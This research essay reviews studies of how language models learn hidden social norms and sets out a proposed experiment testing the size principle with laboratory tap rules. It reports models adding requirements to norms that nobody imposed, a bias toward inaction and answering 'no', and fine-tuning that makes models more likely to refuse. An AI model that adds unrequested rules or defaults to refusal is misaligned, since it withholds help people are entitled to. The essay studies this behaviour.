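A language model plays a newcomer in a simulated world of small rooms, such as a café or a clothing store. Five to nine scripted characters act under a hidden norm, and at least one of them breaks it. The newcomer has a simple task, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving. Whenever anyone breaks the norm, a red X marks that character for one turn. The 50 norms are deliberately arbitrary and cover which door to leave by, which way to walk around the room, how to queue and who may sit where.

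The newcomer has 200 turns to learn the norm, and after each one it updates a written statement of what it thinks the norm is. After the last turn, the researchers freeze the statement and start new episodes. The model succeeds only if it finishes its task without ever breaking the norm.

Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 55.3 percent of episodes, GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 24.0 percent, while several smaller models almost never did. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, it succeeded in 90.7 percent, so its main difficulty was learning the norm. People reached 88 percent, but that figure counts only the best of about four attempts at each norm.

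The scores give some evidence of whether the model's idea of the norm was too broad or too narrow. Opus 5 reached 95.7 percent of its goals, with two goals per episode, so it left at most 8.6 percent of episodes unfinished. It failed 44.7 percent of episodes, so in at least 36 percent it finished the task but broke the norm. A model that had only made the norm too broad would rarely do this, because obeying a broad prohibition also means obeying any narrower one inside it. Some of these failures may be mistakes in applying a correct belief, but most of them probably came from beliefs that left out something the norm forbids.

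There were errors in the other direction too. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol came to believe that nobody may move within six squares of a member of another group. Over the next 56 turns, it saw other characters make 173 such moves without a penalty, but it kept the belief until one of its own moves received a red X. After only ten of those 173 moves, even a learner who thought that half of all violations went unpunished would have put the odds against the belief at about 1,000 to 1.

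Li, Zhang and colleagues found that the models' beliefs generally improved most after their own violations, less after other characters' violations, and hardly at all after they watched others comply. The stronger models did most of their learning in the first 50 turns, although they kept breaking norms and receiving penalties after that. Most human participants reported relying on watching others, either exclusively or along with learning from their own mistakes.

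None of this tests the size principle, because the newcomer sees both permitted and penalized moves. That is weak sampling, so a good learner can infer much of the norm by elimination. Under all four families of norms, a character is also responsible only for their own moves, not for outcomes someone else caused. Still, the results suggest that models make poor use of evidence from watching others, even when it simply contradicts a rule, and the size principle requires a subtler inference.

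### Learning from those who obey

Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, found that some models added requirements to a norm. In their experiment, a small model answers difficult exam questions alongside two other AI agents. These agents share their reasoning with it only if it follows a hidden norm, and otherwise reply just "No response." The norm might be to write more than 400 words, or to replace "because" with the made-up word "brimble".

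A newcomer with only a record of its last ten debates mostly failed to learn any of the 48 norms, even when it ran on a leading model. It did much better when a separate model studied the transcripts and edited its answers to fit in. The researchers then gave individual agents habits that nobody enforced, and the editing models copied those too. In one case the norm required a single symbol, but the model's description of it also required a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish".

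Wynn and colleagues next tested habits that made the task harder, such as opening with a sonnet when answers were limited to 200 words. Children copy pointless actions less when copying puts them at a disadvantage, but the models kept copying. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest editing model, both exam accuracy and norm-following fell by more than half. In *NormGym*, by contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol never mistook an irrelevant habit for the norm. The two studies used different models, and the penalties in *NormGym* were visible and immediate, whereas a refusal to answer doesn't show what went wrong.

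In the debates, the newcomer learned mainly from agents who obeyed the norm, so its examples were mostly of permitted behaviour. When examples are random draws from permitted behaviour, the size principle favours the rule that permits fewer cases, which is the one that forbids more.

In a laboratory with 1,000 possible situations, an act-based rule might forbid 100 and an outcome-based rule 200. The act-based rule then permits 900 situations and the outcome-based rule 800, so each random example of acceptable behaviour that fits both rules favours the outcome-based rule by 900 to 800, or 1.125 to 1. This effect is small, and a random example that violates both rules has the opposite effect, favouring the act-based rule by 2 to 1.

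*Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) studies norm learning in simulated agents, not language models. The agents calculate approximately Bayesian beliefs about 68 possible norms in a world of apple orchards and a river that needs cleaning. A new agent watches three experienced ones and assumes that they follow shared norms while otherwise pursuing their own interests. It then assigns a higher probability to any norm that the others seem to respect against their own interests.

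With five real norms in force, the learner had found 83 percent of them after 300 steps, but only 32 percent of the norms it accepted were real, or about four of 13. A quarter of the way through, it had accepted two or three norms, of which about one was real. Further observation therefore added about three real norms and seven or eight false ones.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan give two reasons. First, agents sometimes comply by accident. For example, because others cleaned the river regularly, nobody moved about while it was more than 55 percent dirty, and the learner concluded that doing so was against the rules. Second, the learner updated its belief in each norm as though that norm were the only one, so a true norm never made an overlapping false one less probable.

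The size principle depends on this competition between rules. A learner who compared the act-based and outcome-based rules each with having no rule would grow surer of both each time a colleague condemned a culprit. The outcome-based rule loses only when compared with the act-based one. A test on language models should therefore ask about cases, because a model asked to rate each rule separately might rate both highly.

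### Rules outside their territory

A model can also apply a rule too broadly, using it where it doesn't hold. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, built 3,500 prompts around pseudoscientific claims in seven subjects, including physics and history. Each prompt contains several worked examples that follow a false rule, along with hints that the rule is, for example, somebody's personal theory. The prompt ends with a question about the real world.

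GPT-5.6 Sol gave the factual answer 49.6 percent of the time and the false rule's answer 40.4 percent of the time. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the false rule's answer 81.9 percent of the time. Greater size didn't help in Alibaba's Qwen3 family. As the models grew from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, their accuracy at learning from valid examples rose from 45 to 72 percent, but the share of factual answers, among those that matched either the facts or the false rule, fell from 27.6 to 24.1 percent.

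A norm also applies only in certain places, since one laboratory's rule about taps doesn't bind the laboratory next door. But these prompts test whether a model recognizes that a rule is false or irrelevant, and the researchers compared prompts with and without examples instead of gradually adding more. The results therefore don't show whether models narrow a norm as examples accumulate.

In the Qwen3 models, removing the worked examples raised the factual share by about 30 points on average, while removing the sentence that stated the rule raised it by only 7.5. The examples apparently mattered much more than the description around them, so an experimenter who explains in one sentence how the examples came about can't assume that the model takes the explanation into account.

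### A preference for doing nothing

Language models seem to treat harmful acts and harmful omissions differently when they already know the relevant norms. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with people on realistic dilemmas. The models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*.

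The preprint *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making* describes a first study with 285 Americans and 22 dilemmas. When cost-benefit reasoning conflicted with a moral rule, the models usually endorsed doing nothing, a preference psychologists call omission bias, and did so more than people did. A second study with 490 people found the same bias, and also found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no".

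These two biases are easy to confuse. In one of 404 Media's examples, your roommate has a serious problem while you are on an important call. You could be asked whether you would leave the call to help, or whether you would stay on the call instead of helping. Answering no to both is a contradiction. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that the models kept both biases in more everyday dilemmas, where people showed neither. There was also some evidence that fine-tuning produces them.

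Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, measured omission bias with 218 pairs of questions. In one pair, a driver has badly injured a deer. The first question is whether the driver should tell a friend to put it down, when the friend will do so only if the driver agrees. The second is whether the driver should stop the friend, who will otherwise put it down. A driver who wants the deer's suffering to end should answer yes to the first and no to the second. One who answers no to both prefers not to intervene, whatever happens to the deer.

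| Model | No to both versions | Yes to both versions | Same outcome preferred in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 30% | 5% | 66% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27% | 8% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 17% | 1% | 82% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |

The larger model in each of the three open families showed less omission bias than the smaller one. These rates overstate how common the bias is, because Lee and colleagues kept only the dilemmas on which simulated philosophers disagreed. Across eight models, the rate of double no answers was 30 percent on those dilemmas and 17 percent on a random selection from the full set.

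Inaction is also the "no" answer in both versions of every question. A model that ignored the dilemma and said no 70 percent of the time would answer no to both versions in 49 percent of pairs and yes to both in 9 percent, which is close to Llama-3.1-8B's figures. So for the weaker models, an aversion to acting and a habit of saying no could produce much the same numbers.

If the omission bias is real, it would probably give models a prior in favour of act-based rules when they learn a new norm. It might not, because choosing what to do in a dilemma differs from judging whether a passer-by broke a rule.

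### Eight running taps

An experiment could separate such a prior from the size principle. A model reads that a laboratory has a rule about taps, without reading the rule. It then reads about one, two, four or eight violations, each by somebody who turned on a tap and left it running. Finally, it judges a person who walked past a tap that a colleague had left running.

Suppose again that passers-by are as common as culprits, so that the outcome-based rule is twice the size of the act-based one. If *k* is the prior odds in favour of the act-based rule, a learner who follows the size principle should give the passer-by this probability of having broken the rule after *n* incidents:

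1 / (1 + k · 2ⁿ)

With equal priors, *k* is 1 and the probabilities are 1/3, 1/5, 1/17 and 1/257. A weak-sampling learner stays where its prior put it.

| Incidents shown | Size principle, equal priors | Size principle, 9 to 1 for act-based | Size principle, 9 to 1 for outcome-based | Weak sampling, equal priors | Weak sampling, 9 to 1 for act-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
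| 1 | 0.33 | 0.053 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.027 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.059 | 0.007 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 8 | 0.004 | 0.0004 | 0.034 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

After three incidents, the size-principle learner with equal priors would be at 1/9 and the weak-sampling learner with the act-based prior would be at 1/10. These values are almost the same, so the experimenter has to compare several list lengths to tell the two learners apart.

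On a logarithmic scale, the odds in favour of the act-based rule change along a straight line:

log odds = log k + n · log(size ratio)

The prior sets the height of the line, and the size principle sets its slope. Fitting the line gives the factor by which each incident multiplies the odds. A factor of 2 would match the size principle exactly, and a factor of 1 would mean the model ignores size.

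An intermediate value is quite likely, because people in the island experiment responded to size far less than the theory predicted. In a laboratory with 1,000 possible situations, a learner that assumes each incident has a one in three chance of being a random draw from the rule's cases would have a ratio of about 1.7.

### Getting a probability out of a model

Yes-or-no answers would hide most of these curves, as they could in the number and city games. A size-principle learner with equal priors and a weak-sampling learner with an act-based prior would both answer no at every list length.

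Researchers can read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" directly from some models. With others, they can ask many times and count the answers, or ask for a number from 0 to 100. Counting is feasible at short list lengths. An experimenter needs about 32 independent answers at each length to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between 1/3 and 1/17. Detecting the difference between 1/3 and 1/5, or between 1/17 and 1/257, takes about 170 at each length. The answers should come from different invented norms, because repeated answers about one norm aren't independent evidence about how models treat norms.

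The results also need checking norm by norm, because the average across norms can fall smoothly even if the model never weighs the two rules. A model that commits to one rule at a time might condemn the passer-by with certainty, then switch rules and excuse him with certainty, after two incidents for some norms and after six for others. Each list length should also be tested in a new conversation, so that the model can't anchor on its earlier answers.

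Two further questions help interpret whether the probability that the passer-by broke the rule falls. The first is about a new culprit who leaves a different tap running. The probability that she broke the rule should stay near 1 as examples accumulate. If it falls too, the model is probably restricting the rule to the incidents it has read. The second is about somebody who does something unrelated, such as eating lunch in the corridor. If the model condemns him more often as the list grows, the violations in the prompt are making it more likely to condemn people in general, which could hide a real narrowing in its answers about the passer-by.

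### Changing how the examples arrive

The size principle predicts that narrowing depends on how the examples were selected. One version of the prompt could say that a colleague drew the incidents at random from a complete log of violations, and another could say that they came from a camera that records only people who turn taps on. The camera would record the same kind of incident whether the rule was broad or narrow, so a size-principle learner should narrow the rule in the first version but not in the second. A model that narrows equally in both is responding to the accumulation of similar incidents, not to the evidence they provide about the rule.

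Li, Liu and colleagues found that examples outweighed the description around them, so the experimenter should also ask the model afterwards whether a passer-by could have appeared in the list. If the model answers correctly but narrows equally in both versions, it has understood how the incidents were selected but failed to use that information. If it answers wrongly, it may just have overlooked the sentence about selection.

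Other versions change the sizes of the rules or the kind of example. This table gives predictions for learners with equal priors. The laboratory has 1,000 possible situations, of which 100 involve culprits and, in every row but the third, 100 involve passers-by.

| What the model reads | Size principle, after 1 | Size principle, after 8 | Weak sampling, after 1 and after 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations drawn at random from a full log | 0.33 | 0.004 | 0.50 |
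| Violations from a camera that records only culprits | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Violations from a full log, with 400 situations involving passers-by | 0.17 | under 0.00001 | 0.50 |
| Acceptable behaviour drawn at random, with no passers-by | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| One violation, then the same one repeated | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Violations from a full log, then one condemned passer-by | 0.98 | 0.28 | 0.95 |

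The third row does for norms what the island experiment did for groups. The prompt has to state how common passers-by are, because otherwise we can't tell what sizes the model assumes. It should also describe a large number of situations, because drawing without repeats from a small set changes the odds. If the log held only 40 incidents, half of them involving culprits, and the colleague never drew the same one twice, eight culprits would favour the act-based rule by 610 to 1 instead of 256 to 1.

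The fourth row covers learning from people who obey, where the curve should rise. A model isn't following the size principle if it grows more lenient towards the passer-by whatever kind of example it reads. The fifth row controls for the effect of repetition alone, as Xu and Tenenbaum did with children.

### A condemned passer-by

The last row of the table adds one incident in which a colleague condemns somebody for walking past a running tap, again on the assumption that one condemnation in twenty is a mistake. The weak-sampling learner then gives the next passer-by a 0.95 probability of having broken the rule, no matter how many culprits came before. The size-principle learner gives 0.98 after one earlier culprit, 0.86 after four and 0.28 after eight.

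This version is most useful when a model starts low and stays there, as the omission bias results suggest some models will. If one example of a condemned passer-by changes its answers sharply, the model was already able to represent the outcome-based rule but gave it a low probability. If even three or four examples change nothing, the model may be unable to learn this kind of rule from examples, or may answer no by default.

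A low starting probability also leaves little room for a fall. Teaching the model a few outcome-based rules about other things first, as Ayars and Nichols did with people, would fix this. If the lessons raise the odds for outcome-based rules to 9 to 1, a size-principle learner's probability for such a rule should fall from 0.82 after one culprit to 0.034 after eight. Teaching changes the height of the line but should not change its slope. The lessons shouldn't use the same question format as the test, because the model might just copy their pattern of answers.

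### Yes, no and the order of the options

A tendency to say no would make every model look as if it preferred act-based rules. To correct for this, the experiment should ask half the questions as "Did he break the rule?" and half as "Did he keep to the rule?", then average the log odds that he broke it. Suppose that without the bias a model would give a 1/3 probability that the passer-by broke the rule, and that the bias triples the odds of "no" with either wording. Its answers will then imply that he broke the rule 14 percent of the time with the first wording and 60 percent with the second. Averaging the log odds cancels the bias and gives 1/3.

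Models' answers can also depend on labels other than yes and no. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" altered models' moral judgments. They concluded that earlier findings about those judgments don't hold up. A norm test should therefore vary the labels and their order, and count a slope as real only if it appears in every format.

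### Norms that nobody has written about

The models may have read about the human experiments and the number game, so the prompts need settings and wording that appear in no published study. A rule about violet lamps in a seed store would work, as long as the stories divide clearly into people who switch a lamp on and people who leave it on. Invented names shouldn't hurt a model's performance much. Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026) tested six models on hidden rules in a fantasy adventure game, and replacing familiar words with nonsense words made very little difference.

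Their study also shows why the experiment should ask for more than a correct answer. People beat the strongest model by 13 percent at completing the tasks efficiently and by 30 percent at stating the rule in words, although only seven people took part. A model could therefore excuse the passer-by correctly and still describe the norm badly, or the reverse. The experiment should ask for the rule last, because GPT-4 labelled objects less accurately when it had to state its rule first.

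Zheng and colleagues made sure their examples contained enough information to determine the hidden rule. But a test of narrowing needs examples that stay ambiguous, so there is no single correct answer to score the model against. The experimenter can only compare the model's curve with the curves that different learners would produce.

Half the invented norms should involve some harm, such as a lamp that kills seedlings, and the other half none. The omission bias studies used dilemmas about harm, so a model may start with a stronger act-based prior for the harmful norms. As with the lessons, a stronger prior should shift the line up or down without changing its slope.

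The experiment would need 4,800 questions to cover forty norms, five list lengths, four versions of the prompt (full log, camera, condemned passer-by and prior lessons), two wordings and three people to judge. Ten repetitions of each would bring the total to 48,000, far fewer than Bazigaran and Sohn put to o1-mini.
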